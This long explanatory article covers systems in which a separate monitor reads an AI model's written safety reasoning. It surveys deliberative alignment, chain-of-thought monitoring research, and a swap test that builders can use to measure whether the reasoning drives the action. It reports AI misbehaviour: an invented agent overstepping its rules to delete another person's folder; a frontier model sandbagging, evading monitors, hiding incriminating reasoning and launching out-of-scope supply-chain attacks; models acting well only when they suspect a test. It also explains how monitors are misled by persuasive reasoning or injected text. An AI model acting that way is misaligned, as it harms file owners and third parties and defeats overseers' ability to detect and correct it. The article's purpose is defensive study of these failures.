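# Separate monitors that read a model's own safety reasoning

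## A model that reasons about safety rules and a second model that reads the reasoning

Some AI models reason in writing about their developer's safety rules before they answer a question or take an action. A developer can have a separate model read this reasoning and raise an alarm or stop the action when something in it is wrong. This hybrid design draws on training methods that teach a model to reason about rules and on chain-of-thought monitoring, the study of what an automated reader can learn from the text a model writes while it works.

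The acting model answers the user or carries out the task. It first writes a chain of thought (CoT), a text in which it works through the problem. The safety specification is the set of written rules on what the acting model may and may not do. The model's in-line safety reasoning is the part of the chain of thought that applies those rules to the case at hand. The monitor is a separate model that reads the acting model's reasoning, and often its actions, and flags suspected violations. Developers produce both models by fine-tuning (further training) a base model, a model already trained on a large body of general text. The two can start from the same base model or from different ones.

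### How a model learns the text of its rules

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, its method for training in-line safety reasoning, in December 2024. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, people who know the rules rate a model's answers. In Constitutional AI, also older, another model rates them against a list of principles. OpenAI's announcement, *Deliberative alignment* (2024), points out that both older methods use the rules only to produce training labels. The model being trained never sees the text of the rules and has to work out the standard from examples.

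In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) taught OpenAI's o-series reasoning models the text of a safety specification. The specification has a content policy for each category of risk, such as self-harm or illicit behaviour. Each policy defines its terms and sorts requests into those the model should answer, those it should refuse, and those that need a "safe completion", such as a supportive reply with helpline numbers to someone who writes about suicide. Style guidelines cover the wording of responses, for example that a refusal should contain a one-sentence apology and no lecture.

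Training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has seen no safety training data. The researchers give it a prompt and the relevant policy, tell it to cite the passages that apply, and collect its chain of thought and answer. A judge model that also has the policy scores each result several times, and the researchers use the lowest score because any single reading may overlook a fault. They discard the weak results, delete the policy from the remaining prompts, and fine-tune the model on these examples. This teaches the model to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown it. During the reinforcement learning that follows, the model answers new prompts, the judge scores the answers against the policy (this time without seeing the chain of thought), and training strengthens the reasoning that led to high scores.

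When Guan and colleagues left the safety data out of either stage, the model did worse than with the full method but better than with no safety training. Pasting a summary of all the policies into the prompt of a model without this training also worked less well. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to trick a model out of its rules), o1 scored 0.88 and the older GPT-4o scored 0.37.

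For anyone who wants to read the reasoning, it matters more how often the chain of thought refers to the right category of policy. Guan and colleagues measured this in a variant of o1-mini with reduced training. When the correct response was a refusal, the chain of thought referred to the right category in 75% of cases, compared with 27% for a model without the safety training. For safe completions, the figures were 91% and 21%. A reader would therefore have found no reference to the relevant policy in a quarter of the refusal cases, and the researchers describe their classifier as generous. A reference to the right category also doesn't show that the model applied the rule correctly.

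The approach is still in use in some form. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on the company's current flagship, says reasoning allows OpenAI's models to follow its guidelines and policies.

### An invented example: tidying a shared drive

In an invented case, an office manager asks an AI agent with access to the company's shared drive to tidy it because space is running out. The agent's safety specification forbids it to delete files that belong to anyone but the requester, unless the owner has agreed. While listing the drive's contents, the agent finds a large folder that belongs to a colleague in another department. Nobody has opened it for fourteen months.

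The agent cites the rule in its chain of thought and notes that the folder is not the office manager's. It then reasons that the owner must have abandoned a folder left alone for so long, that the rule exists to protect files people still use, and that the rule therefore does not cover this folder. It prepares a delete command. The monitor reads the reasoning before the command runs and flags the passage, because the specification contains no exception for unused files and a last-opened date does not show that the owner has given the folder up. The system holds the command, and the agent has to ask the owner.

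The agent had the right rule, but it assumed a fact it had not checked and took a step the rule does not permit.

### Three arrangements and what defeats them

If the company relies on in-line reasoning alone, one misjudgement by the acting model is enough to cause an unsafe action, because the model that wrote the exception also acts on it. Somebody may read the logged chain of thought after an accident, but an inspector sees only the result at the moment of action. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found such misjudgements in models that had learned the form of safety reasoning. They used reasoning from seven teacher models to train six smaller student models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and the students still gave unsafe answers. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, many of the prompts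 on which a student had failed produced a safe answer more than half the time, so whether a given answer was safe depended partly on chance.

The unsafe answers were also closer, in the students' internal representations, to the models' behaviour before safety training. Pathmanathan and Huang selected whichever of the eight answers was least like the original model, which cut the rate of successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. These are small models that learned from other models' reasoning, and a frontier model may retain its training better. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a well-formed safety argument as proof of a safe outcome.

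An external judge is a separate model that receives the acting model's inputs and outputs but not its reasoning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in wide use. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and in auto mode a classifier decides whether the riskier commands may run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's prose and tool results. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, auto mode is now standard on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

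In one incident that informed the design, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository. The agent listed the remote branches, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The classifier should block such a command because the request is vague and the deletion irreversible. On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases of agents overstepping, it let about nine (17%) through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as consent.

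This kind of judge fails when an unauthorised action looks authorised from outside. On the shared drive, the owner's name appears only in the directory listing, and the guess that the owner had abandoned the folder appears only in the chain of thought. A judge that sees only a request to tidy up and a command to delete lacks both pieces of information. It can either block every deletion of this sort, including many harmless ones, or trust the request.

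In the hybrid, the monitor receives the request, the proposed action and the argument connecting them. It fails when the argument seems sound but the action breaks the rules. The acting model may have left out the deciding factor, or the monitor may make the same mistake as the acting model or recognise the violation but not flag it. Anthropic treats its own judge and chain-of-thought monitoring as complements. The judge can catch a model that hides bad reasoning and then takes a forbidden action, while chain-of-thought monitoring can catch a bad intention behind an action that looks harmless.

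OpenAI now runs something close to this combination. Its *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, reports misalignment monitoring on all external use in which Astra operates tools. The system parallels an internal one that monitors the model's full activity, including its chain of thought, and pages people who can stop the work. OpenAI calls the model's own alignment the primary lever and the monitoring an additional layer. No published experiment appears to have compared such a combination with each part alone. The case for it rests on an argument, and most of the evidence comes from chain-of-thought monitoring in general, where the acting model may have had no specification to reason about.

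### The argument for the hybrid

The argument starts from the claim that the chain of thought shows the rule the model applied, the facts it assumed and how it got from the rule to the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect useful content there. The first is necessity. In a Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, information moves through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a piece of text. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes something down and then reads it. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. Researchers have caught models writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test.

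The necessity argument is weaker for safety rules than it looks. Deciding whether an ownership rule covers an old folder, for example, doesn't take a long calculation, and a capable model could probably do it without writing out its reasoning. In-line safety reasoning therefore depends mostly on the model's propensity to reason in writing, which Korbak and colleagues themselves say is not generally robust. Deliberative alignment strengthens the habit of citing rules, but the cited rule may not determine what the model does.

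This premise would fail if models were found to act on reasons they leave out of the text. In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) reported that models often fail to suppress information in their reasoning even when instructed to. He also argued that critics overstate the problem by testing tasks too easy to need a chain of thought. Less than a year later, OpenAI found that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors. According to the system card, as quoted by Gizmodo, merely telling the model that a monitor is present can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

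The evasion findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and it infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That limit would do little to protect the hybrid, because applying a simple rule to a simple case takes little reasoning.

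If the reasoning does expose all this, the argument still needs a second reader who can find the fault. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) holds that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes a design in which an independent monitor runs alongside the acting model and reads each step of reasoning as soon as it is complete. The monitor returns a verdict with the type of error, a confidence score and a quotation of the faulty passage. In the shared drive example, it would quote the sentence that puts abandoned folders outside the rule.

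But spotting a bad exception is different from spotting "Let's hack". The agent on the shared drive doesn't admit to anything. It gives a well-meant argument that contains a mistake, and the monitor has to find the mistake. This premise fails if monitors with all the relevant information still accept faulty arguments, and one study comes close to showing that they do. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three reasoning models analyse computer code for security flaws. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the final answer and the reference answer. For the smallest model, the jury gave the right grade in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have been right in 53%. Across all three models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect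 analyses as incorrect.

The jury even unanimously accepted an account of a memory overflow that was based on a misunderstanding of how the code handles text. Two human reviewers with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the material did allow better judgement. When a stricter marking scheme required quoted evidence from the code, the jury made the opposite error and called almost nothing correct. The study is small and concerns technical correctness, whereas a monitor in a hybrid would check conduct against written rules, which may be easier than checking memory handling. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a model can follow an argument well enough to refute it.

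The remaining premise is that the two models have different goals. The acting model is trying to tidy the shared drive, and the exception lets it finish. The monitor only has to compare the acting model's argument with the specification. This difference matters most for what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve of.

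The separation fails if the monitor adopts the acting model's view of the case. Anthropic hides the agent's prose from its classifier so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on Anthropic's set of overeager actions. This is the most direct evidence against the hybrid, but it is weak. Anthropic doesn't report the size of the drop, and it added both kinds of text together, so the agent's prose may not have caused the drop.

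A monitor with no stake in the task can still make the same mistakes as the acting model, particularly if both come from one base model. This concern is more than theoretical, because Pathmanathan and Huang traced unsafe behaviour in their student models back to the students' original models. Evidence that related models overlook each other's violations would similarly weaken the case for using one to monitor another.

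### What the developers propose

Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, published their position paper in July 2025. They want developers to build evaluations of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can tell from a model's reasoning and actions what the model is doing and why. They also want developers to publish the results in the safety reports that accompany new models and to weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version.

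The paper warns that a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the task does not require written reasoning. It adds that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that future models may learn to hide what they are doing. It therefore recommends chain-of-thought monitoring only as an addition to other safety research, inside a system of several layers that "hopefully have uncorrelated failure modes". The two layers of a hybrid read the same text, so whether their failures are uncorrelated needs to be tested.

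The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, turned much of this into suggested norms in its January *Issue Brief* (2026). It asks developers to publish monitorability evaluations and treat monitorability as a key safety feature. It also suggests that, all else equal, they avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long calculations. The Forum concedes that chain-of-thought monitoring is "not a silver bullet" and will miss harms that need no complex reasoning.

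According to both documents, the benefits of training the reasoning directly might also outweigh the loss of monitorability. This exception is relevant to deliberative alignment because its fine-tuning stage trains the chain of thought directly. Neither document establishes whether a developer can do this and still trust the reasoning that the monitor reads.

GPT-6 Astra is an early test of how much the norms constrain developers. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model uses recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more of its step-by-step work internally before it writes anything. If the report is right, OpenAI used the kind of architecture the Forum had asked developers to avoid, all else equal. OpenAI measured and published the fall in monitorability, as both documents recommend, then released the model with more monitoring.

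## Checking that the written reasoning shapes the action

Safety reasoning reveals little to a monitor if the acting model makes its decision outside that reasoning. In the shared drive case, the agent wrote that the owner had abandoned the folder, then prepared to delete it. This argument may have led to the decision, in which case the agent would have asked the owner if it hadn't written it. But the agent may instead have decided to delete the folder as soon as it saw how much space it took up, and written the argument as a justification. In that case, it would have found another excuse without this one. The agent could also write that the folder belongs to someone else and that it must ask first, then delete the folder anyway.

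If the written argument leads to the decision, a monitor that finds the mistake in it has found the cause of the violation. If the argument only justifies a decision the model has already made, the monitor can still stop an action that has a bad justification, but a good justification is no evidence that the action is safe. If the text gives the right answer but the model acts differently, the monitor has to compare the text with the action. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful when it reflects the process that led to the answer. Monitoring doesn't need perfect faithfulness, as Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) note in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, but the text has to contain some sign of what the model will do.

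### Whether the text changes the answer

Most of the evidence concerns refusals of harmful requests, which are easy to label and repeat. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) gave four open models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. Each model wrote five independent traces (complete chains of thought) per request, and the researchers sampled five answers from each trace. An automated grader that saw only the request and the answer scored each answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

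The researchers then compared the standard deviation of all 25 scores for a request with the average standard deviation within a single trace. Suppose a request has two traces, and every answer from one scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1. The overall standard deviation is 0.5 and the standard deviation within each trace is 0, so the choice of trace explains all the variation.

Fixing the trace reduced the spread in all four models. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI trained by deliberative alignment, is the most like the acting model in a hybrid. Its average spread within a trace was 0.003, so the trace almost completely determined the answer. But its overall spread was also the smallest of the four, because it refused most requests whatever it wrote in the trace.

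All runs on the same request share the same internal state until the model begins to write, so when they end differently, the difference must come from the text. These models therefore don't always decide before they start reasoning. This doesn't show that the safety argument determined the answer, because a complete trace often ends with a verdict such as "Must refuse", and the answer may simply follow that verdict. For requests that a model refuses every time, the experiment can't show whether the trace had any effect.

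In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) compared four open models' answers with and without reasoning, drawing 32 answers per request in each condition. Depending on the model and the type of request, between 70% and 97% of requests got the same majority result either way. Where reasoning changed the result, it made no model better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models tended to comply more with both types, and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, tended to refuse more of both.

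### When the model settles on an answer

To find where a trace settles the answer, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut traces after each sentence and had the model finish its reasoning ten times from every cut. They did this for 32 requests per model, chosen because the answer depended heavily on the trace. In GPT-OSS-20B, the answers converged gradually. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, they often converged after the first sentence.

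One request was for instructions on committing identity theft with stolen credit cards. When the trace opened with the model "trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", the average compliance score over 15 runs was 0.98. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the score was 0.00. The same sentences had nearly the same effect on another small model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1. The choice of opening sentence determined whether the model complied, but a monitor that checked either sentence against a safety specification would find no faulty argument in it.

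The results of Ri and colleagues suggest that models in general decide early whether to refuse. They cut eight traces per request at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and drew eight final answers from each cut. If a share *q* of the answers from one cut are refusals, 4*q*(1 − *q*) measures how much those answers disagree, from 0 when all agree to 1 when half are refusals. The average was below 0.2 at the 20% cut. If the level of disagreement were the same in every trace, about one answer in twenty would differ from the rest.

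They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) instead of its text. From the activations at the trace's first token, or piece of text, the probe could tell eventual refusals from eventual compliance with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The text of that token predicted little or nothing.

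Both studies tested GPT-OSS-20B, whose decision seems to form gradually in one and almost at once in the other. The choice of requests probably explains much of this difference. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for decision points only where the trace made a large difference, while Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, many of which may never have been in doubt. After cutting the trace, Yamaguchi and colleagues let the model continue reasoning, whereas Ri and colleagues had it answer immediately. An immediate answer shows how strongly the model favored a response at that point, but not whether further reasoning would have changed it. The probe has a similar limitation, because it may detect how blatant a request is, which makes refusal likely but not certain.

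In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse at each point in its reasoning. In poorly aligned models, this refusal score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, then dropped abruptly over the last few tokens, which close the reasoning. Better aligned models, including Phi and the Qwen3 thinking models, showed little or no drop. When the researchers cut the reasoning short, the drop shrank and the models refused more often.

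A model can recognise a harmful request for most of its reasoning and then comply, which is close to a mismatch between its reasoning and its action. Yin and colleagues traced this drop in refusal to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Turning off 3% of the heads brought the success rate of attacks below 10%.

Yin and colleagues' finding that the refusal signal stays high until the end of the trace conflicts with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that the opening sentence often settles the answer. Both groups studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The probe's training data may explain the conflict. Yin and colleagues took their examples of refusal from a set of harmful requests and their examples of normal answers from ordinary conversations, so the probe may have learned to detect harmful subject matter. A high score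 in the middle of a trace would then mean that the model had detected the harmful content, whether or not it was going to refuse. The experiment with the attention heads is stronger evidence because it changed the models' answers, but it doesn't establish when those answers were settled.

### What a reader can tell from the text

A reader may be unable to predict the answer from a trace, even when the trace determines it. Chan and colleagues gave people and models harmful requests with the complete chains of thought and asked them to predict whether the final answers would be safe. They compared these predictions with those of a linear probe on the reasoning model's activations. They used F1, which combines the share of safe answers a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. For the reasoning model s1.1-7B, the probe scored 69, 71 and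 74 on three sets of requests, while GPT-4.1-nano, reading the text, scored 52, 51 and 55.

The larger GPT-4.1 also did worse than the probe, even with 100 labelled examples in its prompt, and so did seven graduate students in computer science. Students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who had not, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the probe had a higher F1 score than a text classifier that processed the reasoning paragraph by paragraph, but the classifier had a higher area under the precision-recall curve (61 against 54).

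The low scores fit the findings of Ri and colleagues, who had three frontier models label every sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, compliance or neither. Between 15% and 34% of traces changed direction at least once. The researchers then sampled 100 answers from the text before each change and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer, and about three quarters came when the answer was already almost certain. A monitor that assumed each change of direction affected the answer would usually have been wrong. The changes that did affect the answer nearly always moved it in the direction the text implied.

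These results may not carry over to a hybrid. Chan and colleagues studied models trained on science and mathematics problems, with no safety training afterwards. A single trace from such a model often contains both a statement that the request is illegal and a plan for answering it. Deliberative alignment should produce more consistent text, and the results for GPT-OSS-20B are some evidence that it does.

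However, training a model on policy-based reasoning doesn't guarantee that the reasoning shapes its actions. One of the methods that Ri and colleagues tested, STAR-1, fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 examples of safety reasoning based on written policies. It cut Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 41%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6% to 46%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it raised compliance with harmful requests from 27% to 72%. None of the training methods consistently made the reasoning more decisive. These results are only weak evidence against OpenAI's method, deliberative alignment, because STAR-1 lacks its reinforcement learning stage. Still, a builder can't assume that a model trained on good safety reasoning uses it.

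The bigger difference is between answering a request and carrying out a task. A harmful request usually contains everything the model needs in order to refuse. The agent on the shared drive learns who owns the folder only after listing the drive's contents, so it can't have made an informed decision at the first token. It may still have been inclined to delete things from the start. Experiments on refusals can't measure how strong that inclination is in an agent. Also, all the models in these four studies were small or medium-sized.

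### Anti-scheming training

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, worked with OpenAI on an experiment closer to the hybrid. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason from a specification that forbade covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming in a test. Across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

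The training clearly changed what the models did in these evaluations, but it is harder to tell whether the written reasoning caused the change. Counting how often a model cites the specification isn't enough to show this, because a model can learn to cite a rule and to obey it as two separate habits.

After the training, the models also wrote more often that they were probably being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness makes covert actions less likely and that its absence makes them more likely. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they think they are being checked. This is a problem for a monitor because a chain of thought can cite the right rule and end in the right action, yet the model may have chosen that action because it believed it was being tested.

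### When a model recognises a limit and exceeds it

In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported mismatches in a current frontier model. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges. Astra had to break into a particular machine, and its instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated every response to Astra's commands, so its actions had no effect outside the test. The institute ran 100 scenarios five times each, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

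In 29% of the runs, Astra tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project that the target appeared to use, although the project was outside the scope of the challenge. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which the institute tested on fewer scenarios. In a typical case, Astra researched the project's maintainer, wrote and tested the code, created a false identity, and asked the maintainer to accept a change with the code hidden in it.

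Souly and colleagues had access to Astra's full chain of thought. They analysed it for the ten scenarios that had most often led to such behaviour in early testing, so the results describe conditions that bring out the problem, not Astra's usual conduct. Astra frequently reasoned about the scope of its task. It sometimes attacked a target after classifying it as out of scope, on the grounds that the attack was harmless by design, that no rule explicitly forbade it or that no other route was left. In other runs it rationalised the attack as within scope.

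In 82% of these runs, Astra asked for permission to take a particular action. It always got the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after writing that the reply was probably automated. When the institute added a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

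A monitor is best placed to catch a violation of this kind because it doesn't have to work out Astra's real motive. If Astra writes that a target is out of scope and then prepares to attack it, the monitor can see the contradiction, and the action is wrong whether or not the stated excuse caused it. The monitor also doesn't need more technical knowledge than Astra, because Astra has already applied the limit to the case. It only has to check Astra's action against Astra's own conclusion. This is much easier than finding the error in the argument about the abandoned folder, where the agent's conclusion and action agree.

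Reading the reasoning can help even where the action alone looks suspicious. A judge that sees only commands might recognise malicious code when Astra delivers it, but a monitor that reads the reasoning can step in earlier, when Astra is still looking into the maintainer and has written down why. It can also see that the supposed permission came from an automated message. Misread consent explained most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its judge for Claude Code.

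Souly and colleagues analysed the transcripts afterwards, using language models whose judgements people had checked, and did not test a live monitor. In its separate work on cheating in cyber evaluations, AISI likewise used a language model that reads the full sequence of reasoning and actions, so the approach works at least as an inspection after the fact. Astra's reasoning is harder to inspect, though, because it is terse (one passage describes a project's maintainer as "external, real") and differs enough from that of earlier models that the institute's tools sometimes missed passages in which Astra called its surroundings simulated. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra could also keep incriminating content out of its reasoning when told to. This is a further reason for caution, because a monitor can only compare a model's actions with conclusions the model has written down.

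The main doubt about the findings is that Astra may have behaved worse because it suspected a simulation. It often discussed the possibility, correctly pointed out some flaws in the environment and sometimes gave them as its reason for attacking. But it also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. It once declared a string synthetic because it was 63 characters long, when the string had the expected 64. Souly and colleagues conclude that Astra's suspicion may have been a justification for the attacks rather than the cause. They note a similar pattern in recent incidents involving Anthropic's models, and Anthropic lists "biased reasoning" among the recurring problems in its investigation of those incidents.

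### A swap test for builders

To measure how much an acting model depends on its safety reasoning, a builder can keep the prompt fixed, change the reasoning, and count how often the action changes. Most of this technique comes from the experiments on refusals.

The builder first collects cases where the specification gives a clear answer, including some where the model occasionally breaks the rule. For each case, they save all the instructions, conversation and tool results the model had seen when it decided. They then cut off the chain of thought just before it states a verdict. If the edited text still ended with "so I will delete it" or "so I must ask", the test would only show that the model carries out a plan it has just read.

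From this point, the model acts repeatedly in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system where deletions do no damage. Each run starts from one of four versions of the reasoning: the original, a rewording with the same meaning, one with the deciding sentence changed to mean the opposite, and one with the safety reasoning removed. The table shows invented results for two agents on the shared drive, with 100 runs in each condition.

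| Reasoning from which the agent continues | Agent A deletes the folder | Agent B deletes the folder |
|---|---|---|
| Original: the owner has abandoned the folder | 92 | 92 |
| Same argument in other words | 90 | 91 |
| Reversed: an unused folder still belongs to its owner | 8 | 89 |
| No safety reasoning | 55 | 90 |

Reversing the argument lowers Agent A's deletions by 84 percentage points, while rewording it lowers them by 2. The 82-point difference is an estimate of how much the argument's content matters. For Agent B, the estimate is 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Agent A's reasoning produces its action, so a monitor that finds the mistake in the reasoning has found what needs correcting. Agent B deletes the folder regardless of what it has written. A monitor may still catch Agent B's bad excuses, but it should give little weight to good ones, and the builder would do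 better to rely on checks of the action.

The rewording is an essential control. In the identity theft example, the small DeepSeek model complied after one opening sentence and refused after a very similar one. Without the control, a builder would have seen a huge effect and might have concluded that the model follows arguments, when it was reacting to the wording.

The number of runs also matters. With 100 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 7 percentage points. With ten runs per condition, it can be as high as 22 points, which is enough to hide a substantial effect.

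Running the test twice is also useful, once with the model acting immediately after the edited text and once with it free to continue reasoning. If the model initially follows a reversed argument but corrects it when allowed to continue, it is using its reasoning in a way that the immediate version would miss. Edited text may also read unlike the model's own writing, which can affect how the model responds. The builder can reduce this problem by taking replacements from other traces that the same model wrote for the same case.

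Deleting the safety reasoning may have little or no effect because a model that has learned its specification well can act correctly without writing the rule down. This is good for safety, but it means the text gives the monitor less information. Cases in which the model sometimes breaks the rule are therefore more informative. The share of unedited runs in which the model states one conclusion and acts on another needs to be measured separately. Neither this share nor the effect of deletion shows how many violations a monitor would catch, so the monitor itself also needs to be tested.

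The swap test could also help show whether Astra attacked because it believed its target was simulated, which AISI's results leave open. A tester with access to Astra's chain of thought could take the runs in which Astra called its target simulated, replace that passage with one that describes the target as real, and count how often Astra still attacked. If the rate stayed the same, the claim that the target was simulated was probably an excuse. If the rate fell sharply, Astra's belief about its surroundings affected its behavior, and the 29% would be a less reliable guide to what it does outside a test.

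## Choosing what the monitor reads and what it is asked

If the swap test shows that an agent's safety reasoning affects what it does, the builder can start work on the monitor. In the shared-drive example, the monitor could receive the office manager's request, the tool results (mainly the directory listing), the agent's reasoning, the delete command and the safety specification. The problems it can detect depend on which of these it receives.

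### What each input adds

A monitor that reads only the agent's actions misses any evidence in the file listing and the agent's assumptions. If it reads only the reasoning, it can find the invented exception for abandoned folders, but it would miss a command that deletes the folder's entire parent directory or contradicts a sound conclusion.

A hybrid monitor therefore needs both sources, but perhaps not all of each. In tests on agents' transcripts, monitors that based their verdict on selected passages often did better than monitors that used everything. Monitors with no access to the reasoning did worst most often.

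The user's request determines what the agent is authorised to do. An agent that paraphrases the request can turn "tidy the drive" into "delete everything nobody has opened for a year", which permits more. The monitor should therefore see the user's own words, although it can still read consent into them that the user never gave.

Tool results are the monitor's only evidence about the drive that doesn't come from the agent, but they also contain text written by outsiders. A file in the folder could contain a statement that its owner has approved the deletion, or instructions to whatever model reads it, an attack called prompt injection. A builder can limit this risk by passing on only the fields the monitor needs, such as the owner and the last-opened date, and leaving out file contents. Training may also help. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin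 and Roger (2026) trained a monitor on conversations with injections in the user's messages, and it also became more resistant to similar injections in an agent's messages.

Without the specification, the monitor has to use its own idea of reasonable conduct, and many people would find it reasonable to delete a folder nobody has opened for fourteen months. A monitor that is given the specification reads the rules afresh each time, while the acting model learned them in training. When the developer amends a rule, the monitor applies the new version immediately, but the acting model follows the old one until someone retrains it. A jump in alarms after an amendment may only reflect this delay.

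Some violations don't show up in any single transcript. Suppose the specification tells the agent to treat all departments alike, and the agent asks owners in finance before deleting but never asks owners in sales. Each case may look acceptable by itself. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested monitors on transcripts that individually contain no information about whether the model broke the rule. Monitors that saw one transcript scored about 50%, which is chance. With a second transcript for comparison and the text of the rule, they averaged 90% on short exchanges. A monitor for such rules has to compare several cases, and using a better model won't make up for a missing comparison.

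### When the agent's account persuades the monitor

Reasoning that reveals a mistake can also persuade the monitor to accept it. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the reasoning in 800 records of agents carrying out tasks on the web, leaving the actions and observations unchanged, and had leading models judge the agents' performance. The rewritten reasoning raised the judges' rate of false positives, meaning failed tasks accepted as successes, by up to 90%. The equivalent error for a safety monitor is a missed violation.

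Invented signs of progress misled the judges more than changes of style did. Different prompts and more computation for the judges reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

The researchers wrote the misleading reasoning themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often agents produce such text unprompted. It also concerned success at a task, not obedience to a rule. But many judges accepted the false account even though they were given the real actions and observations. A monitor that has the evidence must also be made to check the agent's claims against it.

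One remedy is to put the comparison into the input. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) added notes to transcripts on where each command came from, which actions were security-sensitive and which effects the task disallowed. It found that the notes gave monitors an explicit reason to doubt harmless-sounding explanations. On the shared drive, such a note might read "target folder: owner is not the requester". The system would have to generate the note from the file permissions, since a note written by the agent would itself need checking.

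A builder could also have the monitor list the relevant facts from the tool results before it sees the agent's reasoning. When the monitor then read the agent's statement that the owner has abandoned the folder, it could compare the statement with its list, which would contain no such fact. The builder would need to test whether this helps on their own cases.

### Four checks on a piece of safety reasoning

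"Is this reasoning safe?" is a poor question for the monitor because it doesn't define what counts as a fault. Splitting the audit into four checks makes it easier to specify and its mistakes easier to trace. Here is how the agent on the shared drive does on each check.

| Check | What the monitor needs besides the reasoning | Result on the shared drive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: did the agent cite the right rule? | Request, specification | Pass. The ownership rule governs the case. |
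| Facts: are the facts it states true? | Tool results | Fail. The listing gives an owner and a date, but no sign that the owner has given the folder up. |
| Inference: does the conclusion follow from the rule and the facts? | Specification | Fail. The rule has no exception for unused files. |
| Action: does the action match the conclusion? | The command | Pass. The agent concluded that it may delete the folder, and it prepares to delete it. |

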